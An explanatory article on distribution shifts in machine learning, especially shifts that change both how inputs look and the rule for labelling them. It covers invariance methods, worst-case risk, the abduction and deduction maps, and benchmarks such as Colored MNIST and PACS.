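# Distribution shifts that change both the look of inputs and the rule for labelling them, and what they mean for robust prediction

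## What do robust prediction methods assume stays the same?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a predictor and the data it is later used on. Accuracy can drop, sometimes below the level of guessing, when a hospital buys a new scanner or when a classifier trained on photographs is given a pencil sketch. Robust prediction is the branch of machine learning and statistics that tries to limit this loss. Almost all of its methods assume that some part of the process that generates the data stays the same, and they differ mainly in which part.

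Each example pairs an input X, such as an image, with a label Y, such as the name of the animal in it. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every such pair. A domain is one source of data with its own joint distribution, so photographs can form one domain and sketches another. A predictor f turns an input into a guess at the label, and a loss function ℓ scores how bad the guess is. The risk of f under P is its average loss on pairs that follow P:

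R(f; P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

We have only a finite sample from P, so ordinary training pools the data from all the training domains and picks the predictor with the smallest average loss on that sample. This method, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), is sound as long as new examples follow the same distribution as the training sample.

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) can fail badly when the training and test data come from different distributions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the thought experiment that most of this literature repeats. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but then fail on a cow at the beach. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) showed this kind of failure experimentally in *Conditional Variance Penalties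 and Domain Shift Robustness*. They lowered the image quality of training photographs of people with glasses, and trained a network to detect glasses. Its error was about 2% on new photographs with the same link between quality and glasses, but rose to 65% when they reversed the link.

In domain generalization, the learner has labelled data from several domains and must predict in another from which it has no data. In domain adaptation, the learner has some data from the new domain. Often these are inputs without labels, as in the unsupervised setting of *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017). Neither problem can be solved without assumptions. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, say that without information relating the old domains to the new one, no rule applied to the old data controls the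 risk in the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, say that each algorithm assumes its own type of invariance, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

A joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

The standard names for shifts depend on which factor moves.

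In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y given X) stays the same. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, use gene splicing as an example. The machinery that splices genetic sequences works much the same way across species, but the sequences differ. A model that predicts splicing from sequence should therefore work on a new species, though perhaps not perfectly. A model fitted to finite data is most accurate where the training inputs were dense, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere.

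In label shift, which some authors call prior probability shift, P(Y) changes but P(X given Y) does not. Suppose a medical test comes back positive for 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. In a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill, a positive result means a 90% chance of illness. In a screening programme where one person in ten is ill, the same result means a 50% chance. P(Y given X) differs between the two settings even though the disease and the test are the same.

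In concept shift, P(Y given X) changes because the relation between input and label has itself changed. For example, one office may file a newsletter as spam while another files the same newsletter as ordinary mail. Schölkopf and colleagues define their version, concept drift, more narrowly, as a change in the function from cause to effect while the distribution of the random noise stays the same.

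Label shift and concept shift can both change P(Y given X), so that change alone does not show which one has occurred. Label shift is easy to correct for if P(X given Y) is unchanged and the new label frequencies are known, because Bayes' rule then gives the new P(Y given X). Concept shift has no such remedy, because the old data reflect a labelling rule that no longer holds.

### Mechanisms that change one at a time

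Why should one factor stay put while another moves? The usual answer is causal. A structural causal model writes each variable as the output of a mechanism, meaning a function of the variable's causes. The model that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim use has three lines:

U ~ P(U)  
X ← f_X(U)  
Y ← f_Y(X, U)

U is a latent cause, meaning an unobserved variable that influences the input, the label or both. For a drawing, U might include the animal the artist had in mind and the artist's habits of style. The arrow from U to X is a one-way assignment, so changing U changes X, but editing the finished drawing doesn't change U. An intervention replaces one line of the model and keeps the others, so a new domain is the old model with some lines replaced.

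Schölkopf and colleagues call the underlying assumption the independence of mechanism and input. Under this assumption, the distribution of an effect given its cause contains no information about the distribution of the cause, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. This is plausible for a law of nature but less obviously so for a labelling convention, since people tend to write conventions with particular inputs in mind.

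A small linear example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows what a fixed mechanism buys. Let X₁ be random with variance σ². Let Y equal X₁ plus noise, also of variance σ². Let X₂ equal Y plus noise of variance 1. So X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. There are three ways to predict Y by least squares:

- From X₁ alone, the best coefficient is 1, whatever σ² is.
- From X₂ alone, it is σ²/(σ² + ½), which changes with the domain.
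- From both, the weights are 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂, and these change too.

If the two training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the best joint predictor puts a weight of about 0.91 on X₂ in the first and 0.95 in the second, so ERM relies almost entirely on X₂, the effect of Y. In a new domain with σ² = 0.1, the right weight on X₂ would be 0.09. If an intervention instead sets X₂ to a million, the ERM prediction is off by roughly 900,000. The predictor that uses only X₁ is less accurate in training, but no change to the equation for X₂ can make it fail, because such changes don't affect how Y depends on X₁.

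For images, the same idea becomes a claim about content and style. In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) state a strict version, in which an image is produced by a hidden part c, which stays within its training range, and a hidden part s, which changes. The label depends only on c, while camera angle and lighting belong to s. They say explicitly that the theory does not cover cases where the label depends on s, because prediction outside the training range is then impossible without further help.

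Researchers disagree about whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label in image classification. Schölkopf and colleagues treat recognising a handwritten 7 as a standard case of anti-causal prediction, which means predicting a cause from its effect, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen treat image classification in general this way. Arjovsky and colleagues argue, through a dialogue between two invented students, that in most supervised image tasks the image causes the label. A human annotator looks at the pixels before writing the label, so P(Y given X) should be stable wherever annotators share a nearly deterministic procedure. They allow exceptions, such as an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy.

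Both sides seem right about different labels. The label comes first when someone draws a dog because a researcher asked for one, and the picture comes first when an annotator names an image found online. One data set can contain both kinds of label. The three-line model above covers both cases. If f_Y uses only X and noise, the label depends on the pixels. If f_Y does not use X, the image and label are two effects of one hidden cause.

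### Four requirements on a representation

Most methods for domain generalization act on a representation φ(X), the features that a model computes from an input before it predicts. They try to keep what is stable in those features and discard the rest. But "stable" has several meanings, and Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, point out that these meanings often contradict one another. The table gives the four main meanings, with Wang and Veitch's names for the causal structures.

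| What must match across domains | In symbols | Causal structure that justifies it | A method that pursues it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label, given the features | P(Y given φ(X)) | Confounded descendant | Invariant causal prediction |
| The features, given the label | P(φ(X) given Y) | Anti-causal | Conditional variance penalties |
| The features | P(φ(X)) | Confounded outcome | Feature alignment |
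| The best classifier on top of the features | One w with the lowest risk in every domain | Confounded descendant; anti-causal only if label frequencies match | Invariant risk minimization (IRM) |

In all of the structures, a nuisance factor, such as the lighting in a clinic, affects the input but not the label. The nuisance factor and the label are still linked because they share a hidden cause, whose distribution differs between domains. The part of the input that the nuisance factor does not affect is stable and worth keeping. The structures differ in how this stable part is related to the label and the hidden cause.

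In the anti-causal structure, the label causes the stable features. Wang and Veitch give the example of retinal photographs taken to detect diabetic eye disease. The disease damages blood vessels at the same rate everywhere, so the distribution of vessel damage given the label stays the same. But staff in some places leave the room lights on more often for patients who see badly.

In the confounded-descendant structure, the stable part of the input, φ(X), consists of the causes of the label, and the hidden cause affects the label only through them. Once these causes are known, the domain gives no further information about the label, so P(Y given φ(X)) stays the same across domains. An example is predicting a disease from many medical tests, some of which reflect its causes and others its effects.

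In the confounded-outcome structure, the stable part again influences the label, but the hidden cause now acts on the label directly. An example is predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful when cheerful people both write cheerful reviews and judge generously, and some product types attract more cheerful people than others. The stable features keep the same distribution across product types, but their relation to the label may change.

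The methods in the table try to meet these requirements in different ways. Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2016, fits a regression in every domain for each subset of the input variables, and looks for subsets whose prediction errors have the same distribution in all domains. Arjovsky and colleagues object that the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables and that single pixels make poor causal variables.

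Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) tries to learn features on which the same classifier w is optimal in every training domain. The practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty to the total training risk, equal to the squared gradient of each domain's risk with respect to w, summed over domains. The penalty is positive if a small change to w would lower the risk in some domain, since w is then not optimal there.

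Conditional variance penalties, from Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, require no domain labels, but they do require some images of the same object under different conditions, such as several photographs of one person. The method groups images that share a class and an identity, and penalizes variation in the prediction within each group. Whatever differs between two photographs of the same person wearing glasses is presumably style. The method arrives at the second row of the table indirectly, since it never compares distributions across domains.

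Feature alignment methods try to make the distribution of features the same across domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe two common forms: CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features, and DANN trains the features against a second network so that their distributions match. Arjovsky and colleagues caution that in the linear example above, the distribution of the true cause X₁ differs between domains, so a method that requires equal feature distributions would reject the one variable that works.

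That objection is an instance of a general result. Wang and Veitch prove that a representation free of the nuisance factor satisfies the requirement in the table that matches its causal structure. However, a representation can meet that requirement and still depend on the nuisance factor. Imposing a requirement that doesn't match the causal structure can also do harm. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, give an example in which the features cause the label, but the method requires the distribution of features given the label to be the same across domains. The method must then discard everything that varies with the domain once the label is known, including the causal signal. They propose learning the causal structure from the data along with the representation, which requires training domains that differ in enough ways to distinguish the candidate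 structures.

Even the right representation does not always give a robust predictor. It does in the confounded-descendant case. Wang and Veitch show that in the anti-causal case, the risk in a new domain can rise only through changes in the label frequencies. If one class becomes twice as common, for example, errors on it contribute twice as much to the risk. This increase is usually tolerable. In the confounded-outcome case, they can guarantee nothing without further assumptions, because the relation between the stable features and the label may differ arbitrarily between domains.

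Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's model is even more permissive. It lets the latent cause act directly on the label and on every part of the input, in which case there may be no useful representation that satisfies any of the four requirements. They assume that the mechanism f_Y stays the same or, in terms of probabilities, that the deduction map P(Y given X and U) does.

### Worst-case risk

A different way to express robustness is to list the distributions one might meet and prepare for the worst of them. Call the list 𝒫, the plausible target set. The worst-case predictor, also called the minimax predictor, solves

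minimum over f of [ maximum over P in 𝒫 of R(f; P) ]

The inner maximum finds the distribution on which a given f does worst. The outer minimum picks the f whose worst result is least bad.

The resulting predictor then depends on the choice of 𝒫. One approach includes all distributions within a small distance ε of the training distribution, for some chosen measure of distance. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen instead use the distributions that arise from interventions on style, which may differ greatly from the training distribution in some directions and not at all in others. A third choice is the set of training domains. This helps less than one might hope, because Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under regularity conditions, the resulting predictor is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, and in the linear example every such average still favours X₂.

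The same work links worst-case risk to invariance. Let 𝒫 contain every distribution that interventions can produce while the expected label given its direct causes stays fixed and the label's noise stays bounded. The predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over 𝒫 then uses only the label's direct causes. This result depends on restricting changes to the label's own equation. If interventions can change that equation without limit, every predictor's risk can be made arbitrarily large, so minimizing the worst case doesn't help choose between predictors. A set that allows limited changes to the equation lies between these two cases.

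### Colored MNIST, PACS and OfficeHome

Colored MNIST is a synthetic test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They label digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flip 25% of the labels at random. Finally, they colour each digit red or green so that the colour agrees with the final label in 80% of cases in one training domain, 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain.

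Because 25% of the labels are flipped, a model that ignores colour can be right at most 75% of the time, even if it recognises every digit. *Fishr* (2021) gives the same figure for the ideal shape-only model. In the original experiments, a network trained on grey images scored 73.0% on the test domain. ERM trained on the coloured images scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test domain.

Predicting from shape alone also gives the best worst-case accuracy here. In an equal mixture of the 90% and 10% domains, colour carries no information about the label, so no predictor can exceed 75% accuracy. A predictor's accuracy in its worst domain is never higher than its average over the two, so no predictor has a worst-case accuracy above 75%. Shape alone reaches 75% in every domain.

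The test has several versions. DomainBed, the benchmark suite of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, uses different colour settings (0.1, 0.3 and 0.9), so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the original. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes the original as anti-causal and adds a variant in which the link between colour and label comes from selecting which coloured images enter the data. In that variant, P(Y given X) is the same in every domain, so red and green digits that look much the same can pose a different problem depending on how the link arose.

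PACS and OfficeHome contain real pictures. Li, Yang and colleagues assembled PACS from existing collections and web searches for *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017). It has 9,991 images in four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch) and seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person). OfficeHome, from Venkateswara and colleagues, has about 15,500 images of everyday objects in four domains (art, clipart, product pictures and real-world photographs) and 65 classes. The product pictures have no background, and "art" covers sketches and ornament as well as paintings (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

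Researchers usually evaluate models on PACS and OfficeHome with the leave-one-domain-out protocol, as in *Cross-Domain Ensemble Distillation for Domain Generalization* (2022). They train on three domains, test on the fourth, and repeat until each domain has been the test domain. (Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, despite its similar name, is a way of tuning a model's settings within the training domains.) Accuracy varies greatly with the held-out domain. With ERM, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 97.8% on PACS photographs, 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 77.9% on cartoons. The high accuracy on photographs is probably due in part to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. On OfficeHome, accuracy ranged from 53.4% for clipart to 77.3% for real-world photographs.

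Researchers differ on how far labels keep the same meaning across these styles. Li and colleagues built PACS on the premise that a picture of a dog should be labelled "dog" in any medium. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that in every DomainBed data set except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably doesn't affect the true mapping from image to label. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's method relies on a fixed deduction map, an assumption they describe as only approximate on PACS and OfficeHome.

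## How can a change of appearance change which label is right?

The premise behind PACS, that a picture of a dog should be labelled "dog" in any medium, may fail for some pictures. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim argue that the style of a sketch partly determines its label, because the same silhouette can suggest one category in a sketch and another in a photograph. For example, a square with a triangle on top is a house in a child's drawing, but a photograph with that outline may well show a birdhouse. They offer this argument as a reason their method did no better than most others on PACS, but they did not test it. They think OfficeHome fits their assumptions better because its domains differ mainly in image style and less in content, though one could say much the same of PACS.

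According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), shifts in computer vision mainly change the inputs rather than the labelling rule, because people label different images consistently. The paper adds that changes in the labelling rule, P(Y given X), are common in tabular data because important variables are missing.

Judging either view requires knowing what it means for a labelling rule to change. P(Y given X) depends both on which hidden causes are likely given the input and on which label goes with those causes, so a change in it doesn't necessarily mean that the labelling rule has changed.

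### The abduction map and the deduction map

Suppose the latent cause U has a finite number of values. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(y, u given x) = P(u given x) × P(y given x, u)

The label always occurs together with some value of u, so adding up over all the values gives the probability of the label alone:

P(y given x) = Σ_u P(u given x) × P(y given x, u)

This is the law of total probability, and it needs no causal assumptions. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call P(u given x) the abduction map and P(y given x, u) the deduction map. The computer scientist Judea Pearl also uses "abduction" for the first step of counterfactual reasoning, in which one infers unobserved circumstances from observations.

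The main illustration is a panel of people who answer moral questions. X is the question, Y is the answer, and U is the respondent's unrecorded personality. In one question, a scientist needs to test an intelligence drug on a volunteer, who may suffer permanent mental impairment. To predict the answer, one has to work out who is likely to have responded, and then what such a person would choose. Someone who judges actions by their outcomes may favour the test, while someone who thinks it wrong to use a person as a means will probably refuse. The abduction map differs between panels if they attract people with different values, or if similar people choose different questions to answer. The deduction map stays the same as long as people with the same values answer the same question alike on every panel.

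Bayes' rule shows what can move the abduction map:

P(u given x) = P(u) × P(x given u) / P(x)

Either the causes become more or less common, or they come to look different. A change of look alone can reverse the best guess. Suppose an illustrator draws cats and dogs equally often, and gives pointed ears to 90% of the cats and 10% of the dogs. A drawing with pointed ears then shows a cat with probability 0.9. A second illustrator also draws both equally often, but gives pointed ears to 30% of the cats and 60% of the dogs, so the probability of a cat falls to one third. The best guess is now dog, even though everyone still agrees on which animals are cats.

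*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) proves a general version of this for two inputs, X and X′, that reflect the same hidden variable U. If P(U) and P(Y given U) stay fixed and only the way U produces X changes, P(Y given X) may change while P(Y given X′) stays the same. In the example of the drawings, X′ could be a caption that both illustrators write in the same way.

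A change in how common the causes are can be just as misleading. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies hidden causes, U, that affect both the input X and the label Y. When the distribution of U shifts, P(X), P(Y), P(X given Y) and P(Y given X) can all change, even though P(X, Y given U) stays the same. In the paper's simulated example, Y rises with X within every domain, but a straight line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards because the hidden cause has a different average in each domain.

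Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, built an example of this from census records. They trained a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had jobs, and deliberately left out education. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Their method attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y given X). Adding education to the inputs and retraining on West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. This gain fits their example, in which education was the missing cause, but it doesn't prove that the new rule is stable, because a useful new variable tends to raise accuracy everywhere.

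So the tabular shifts that *LLM Embeddings* attributes to missing variables are not necessarily label-rule shifts. If the missing variable affects the label in the same way everywhere, only the abduction map changes.

### One prediction, several explanations

A small example shows why the two maps are hard to tell apart. Let the hidden cause have two values, u₁ and u₂. For some input x, let u₁ have probability 0.8, and let the label y have probability 0.9 under u₁ and 0.2 under u₂. Then

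P(y given x) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The table shows what happens when one map or both of them change.

| What changes | P(u₁ given x) | P(y given x, u₁) | P(y given x, u₂) | P(y given x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Abduction map | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Deduction map | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Both maps | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Abduction map, by less | 4/7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

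The abduction change alone lowers the prediction by 0.21 and the deduction change alone by 0.16. Together they lower it by 0.31, less than the sum of 0.37, because the new label probability under u₁ matters less once u₁ is less likely. In a mixed shift, the share of the damage due to each map therefore depends on which change we count first.

Two different changes can lower the prediction from 0.76 to 0.60. The deduction map can change, with the label probability under u₁ falling from 0.9 to 0.7, or the abduction map can change, with P(u₁ given x) falling to 4/7, since 4/7 × 0.9 + 3/7 × 0.2 = 0.60. Even unlimited data on X and Y from both domains would not show which map had changed. The difference matters once someone learns the hidden cause of a particular input. If only the abduction map changed, the old rule is then correct again, but if the deduction map changed, a person who knows the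 cause is u₁ will still expect the label with probability 0.9 when the true figure is 0.7.

The same ambiguity exists within a single domain. The data fix the sum at 0.76, but many pairs of maps produce that sum. Neither map is identifiable from X and Y, but choosing one restricts the other, a constraint that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call the abduction–deduction entanglement. They point out that a valid factorization exists for any random variable put in place of U.

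How a shift is classified depends on the choice of U. If U is a constant, the abduction map is trivial and every change in P(Y given X) is a change in the deduction map. If U is the label itself, the deduction map consists of zeros and ones and can never change, so every shift is an abduction shift. Assuming that *some* hidden variable has a stable deduction map therefore rules out nothing unless U is restricted further, because the label always qualifies. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim add several restrictions, mainly on how both maps depend on a network's features.

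Knowing a fixed deduction map can limit the possible predictions in a new domain without determining them. If the map gives label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, a change in the abduction map can move the prediction anywhere between those values but not outside them. A new domain in which P(y given x) is 0.95 must therefore have a different deduction map. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's algorithm searches within such limits.

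An unchanged prediction does not settle whether the maps have changed either. In the example, let P(u₁ given x) fall from 0.8 to about 0.77 while the label probability under u₂ rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The prediction remains 0.76 although both maps have changed. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim exclude such coincidences by assumption. Under this assumption, a stable P(Y given X), which invariant causal prediction looks for, requires both maps to be stable. Their own condition is weaker because it allows the abduction map to vary.

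### Three routes to a different label rule

Most obviously, the right label can change because labelling conventions differ, as with the two offices that file the same newsletter differently. Reddy and colleagues mention food stamps, for which US states set their own eligibility rules, so two identical households can get different decisions in different states.

Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, build such differences into the equation for the label, which contains a parameter θ_Y that may vary by domain:

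Y = f_Y(causes of Y, noise; θ_Y)

They illustrate their model with PACS. The label is whether a picture shows a horse, and the horse's head is one cause of the label, while a saddle is one effect. If annotators in one domain accept a head alone as a horse and those in another require the whole body, θ_Y differs between the domains. We cannot detect this difference from unlabelled pictures of the new domain alone because, as Ng and colleagues point out, infinitely many joint distributions of inputs and labels are compatible with the same distribution of inputs.

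Style itself can also cause the label, as Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest about silhouettes. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead models the domain as changing the rule that leads from content to label. In this model, the style of a single picture does not cause its label, and the styles common in a domain are only a clue to which rule applies there. A rule shared by all domains is the special case in which the domain does not affect the rule.

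These two accounts imply different labels for a sketch placed in a collection of photographs. If style causes the label, the sketch keeps the label that suits a sketch, but if the domain sets the rule, the photograph collection's rule determines the label from the sketch's content. An experimenter could test which account holds by redrawing photographs as sketches while keeping the annotators and their instructions the same. If the labels changed, that would suggest that style rather than convention causes the difference.

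In the remaining route, the true mechanism stays the same, but grouping the values of U can make the labelling rule look as if it has changed. U may contain every detail of how a picture came about, which is too much to model, so Jalaldoust and Bareinboim group its values into a small number of coarse ones. In the moral panel, 27 profiles (three axes with three positions each) replace whole personalities.

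Suppose the coarse cause is "a dog-like animal", which covers both huskies and wolves. For a certain blurry outline, annotators choose "dog" with probability 0.9 if the animal is a husky and 0.3 if it is a wolf. The domains differ only in their mix of animals:

- With 80% huskies and 20% wolves, the probability of "dog" given the coarse cause is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.
- With 40% huskies and 60% wolves, it is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54.

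The deduction map for the coarse cause has changed by 0.24, although the annotators treat huskies and wolves in the same way in both domains. Written out for a coarse value ũ in domain s, the general formula is

Pˢ(y given x, ũ) = Σ P(y given x, u) × Pˢ(u given x, ũ)

where the sum runs over the finer causes u that ũ covers. The label probabilities inside the sum have no index s, because the mechanism is the same everywhere. The mix of finer causes does have one, and it passes its variation on to the left side.

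A fixed mechanism f_Y therefore guarantees a fixed deduction map only if the grouping is fine enough. The exact condition, given by Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, is that the finer details carry no further information about the label once X and the coarse cause are known. They then assume directly that the map for the coarse cause is stable. This avoids the technical problem, but a reader convinced that f_Y never changes still has to accept this second assumption.

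The change of 0.24 in the example is the gap between the two finer label probabilities (0.6) times the change in the mix (0.4). So coarse causes do little harm when they group things that get similar labels, or when the mix hardly varies. Splitting them further reduces the error but leaves more hidden probabilities to infer from the same data on X and Y. Whether a shift is an appearance shift or a label-rule shift can also depend on the level of description. The same change in the mix of animals is an appearance shift for someone who distinguishes huskies from wolves, and a label-rule shift for someone who doesn't.

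### Lost detail and wrong labels

A sketch usually contains less information than a photograph. Missing detail lowers accuracy but does not by itself change the label rule. In the worked example, when a drawing is so vague that u₁ and u₂ are equally likely, the prediction is 0.55 instead of 0.76, but the deduction map is the same.

Lost detail can look like a change in the labelling rule when the input does not show that anything is missing. Suppose a set of photographs and a set of sketches each contain equal numbers of horses and zebras, and stripes are the only clue. Blur hides the stripes of 10% of the photographed zebras, and artists leave them out for 50% of the sketched ones. An animal with no visible stripes is then a horse with probability 1/1.1, or about 0.91, in the photographs and 1/1.5, or about 0.67, in the sketches.

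*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) analyses a fix for this, adding a marker to the input that shows whether each feature is missing. With the marker, a picture without visible stripes has a probability of 1 of being a horse if markings would have been visible and 0.5 if they would not, in both domains. The paper proves that the fix works if features go missing independently of the other features, or depending only on features that are always present. Real artists might well violate this condition, for example by leaving out the markings on horses but drawing the stripes on zebras. A sketch without markings would then certainly be a horse, while a blurred photograph would still have a 0.5 probability of being one.

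Suppose annotators accidentally choose the wrong one of two labels at a rate ε, whatever the picture. This label noise changes a label probability of p to ε + (1 − 2ε)p in the recorded data. If p is 0.9, an error rate of 10% gives 0.82 and an error rate of 30% gives 0.66. When ε is the same in every domain, as with the 25% of flipped labels in Colored MNIST, label probabilities move closer to 0.5, but the rule stays the same across domains.

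If ε differs between domains, the deduction map for the recorded labels changes, even though the right label does not. If annotators make errors less than half the time, and equally often in both directions, the more probable label stays the more probable one. But if they often mistake wolves for dogs and rarely dogs for wolves, their errors can make the other label more probable. A change of rule can also do this, for example by lowering a label's probability from 0.9 to 0.4.

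### The rule depends on the representation

Whether a rule changes also depends on what counts as its input. Suppose annotators give a certain shape the label A with probability 0.9 in photographs and 0.4 in sketches. The rule differs between the two domains for a model that uses only the shape, but a model that uses both shape and style can apply one rule to both domains, because its probabilities can depend on the style. If sketches make up 30% of the pictures with this shape in a new collection, the probability of A given the shape alone is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. This differs from both 0.9 and 0.4 only because the mix of styles differs.

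This weakens the silhouette argument as Jalaldoust and Bareinboim state it. In their model, the label mechanism f_Y takes the whole image as input, and a whole image normally shows whether it is a sketch. A silhouette in ink and the same silhouette in a photograph are different values of X, so they can have different labels under one fixed deduction map. That map changes only if the same image with the same hidden cause gets different labels in different domains. Conventions or a coarse latent variable can cause this. Style can cause it only if the model's features leave out style, which is what many invariance methods are designed to do.

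Keeping the style in the representation makes the rule stable, but it doesn't solve the prediction problem for a new style, because the learner has no data on that part of the rule. For example, a rule that gives the shape a probability of 0.9 in every style agrees with the true rule on every photograph, so a learner trained only on photographs can't determine which rule is right for sketches, however many photographs it sees. Any feature that reveals the domain makes the rule invariant automatically, because no input then occurs in more than one domain and no labels can conflict.

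Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this also undermines the usual definition of concept shift. That definition compares the two domains' P(Y given X) at the same x and averages the difference. If x never occurs in the old domain, the old P(Y given x) can be any number without contradicting the old distribution, so the average can be any number too. Cai and colleagues respond by comparing the rules only on inputs that are reasonably common in both domains. If p(x) and q(x) are the input densities in the two domains, they give each x a weight proportional to

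p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This weight is zero wherever either density is zero. If style separates every sketch from every photograph, the weight is zero everywhere, and there are no inputs on which to compare the two.

Chen and Xia instead match each region of the old inputs with nearby regions of the new ones. They use optimal transport, which finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the smallest average distance, and add a small penalty that makes the matching unique. They measure the shift in inputs by the average distance between matched points plus this penalty, and the shift in the rule by the average difference between those points' label distributions.

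For the single shape above, a representation without style gives an input shift of zero and a rule shift of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Including style leaves the rule shift at 0.5, but the input shift becomes the distance between the two styles. The measure therefore gives a nonzero rule shift even where one fixed rule for shape and style would explain all the labels. This is sensible for estimating how far off an old prediction will be when it is applied to the nearest new picture. However, it does not show that the labelling mechanism has changed, and the result depends on which pictures count as near under the chosen distance.

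Adding information to a representation often reduces one kind of shift but increases another. Reddy and colleagues measure concept shift by how much the domain still reveals about the label once the input is known. They prove, under their causal assumptions, that adding variables that carry more information about the label reduces concept shift but makes the inputs differ more between domains. With one shape and equal numbers of photographs and sketches, shape alone gives about 0.21 bits of concept shift and no input shift. Adding the style removes the concept shift but raises the input shift to one bit, because the input now identifies the domain completely. Their result excludes variables that the label causes. Adding such a variable can make a stable rule unstable, as adding X₂, an effect of Y, did in the linear example from *Invariant Risk Minimization*.

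Removing information can have the reverse effect. Cai and colleagues compared ERM with DANN, which trains features to look alike across domains, on satellite images of land use. The labelled training images were from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. DANN reduced the loss due to differences in the features, but its loss due to a change in P(Y given features) was much larger than ERM's, and it was no more accurate on the new images. DANN had also trained on unlabelled later images, but Cai and colleagues evaluated both models on the same labelled ones. The difference in how stable the rule appeared therefore came from the features each model had learned.

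## Does this happen in real images, and can it be measured?

In the experiment suggested above, the same annotators would label photographs and redrawn versions of them. Research on how people recognise sketches comes close to this, but it mostly leaves out the photographs.

### How people name sketches

For *How Do Humans Sketch Objects?*, Eitz, Hays and Alexa (2012) collected 20,000 drawings by non-experts, 80 for each of 250 categories such as "teapot" and "car". Most later work on sketch recognition uses this collection. People asked to name a drawing's category were right 73% of the time, while random guessing would be right 0.4% of the time.

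Some of the errors occur because a sketch leaves out the details that distinguish two objects. *Freehand Sketch Recognition Using Deep Features* (2015) reproduces a drawing that could be a tyre or a donut, and *Deep Embedding using Bayesian Risk Minimization with Application to Sketch Recognition* (2018) lists table and bench, monitor and TV, and panda and teddy bear as pairs that even people find hard to distinguish. A photograph of a tyre would normally show rubber and tread, so the sketch has lost information. The abduction map becomes less certain because a plain ring could come from either object, but anyone who learned what the artist meant to draw would know the label. Schneider and Tuytelaars later selected, from the 250 categories, 160 that people recognise without ambiguity, so results on that subset exclude most such cases.

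Other errors occur because the categories overlap. According to *Sketch-a-Net that Beats Humans* (2015), people labelled only 2.5% of the seagull drawings correctly and mostly chose another bird category. The collection also includes "flying bird", "standing bird" and "pigeon", and a seagull in flight fits two of the four categories. People averaged 24.8% on these four, while a network trained on sketches averaged 42.5%. The drawings contained clues that the network used and people did not, so lost information can't explain the gap.

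The seagulls also show how a real label-rule shift could get into a data set. In this collection, the correct label is the word the artist was told to draw. For a photograph found online, it is often the word a viewer chose. Let U be the animal the artist meant to draw. When U is a seagull, the deduction map gives "seagull" a probability of 1 if the label is the artist's instruction, but only 0.025 on average if the label is a viewer's answer. A data set that took its sketch labels from artists and its photo labels from viewers would therefore have two different labelling rules because of how the labels were collected, not because of the images' style.

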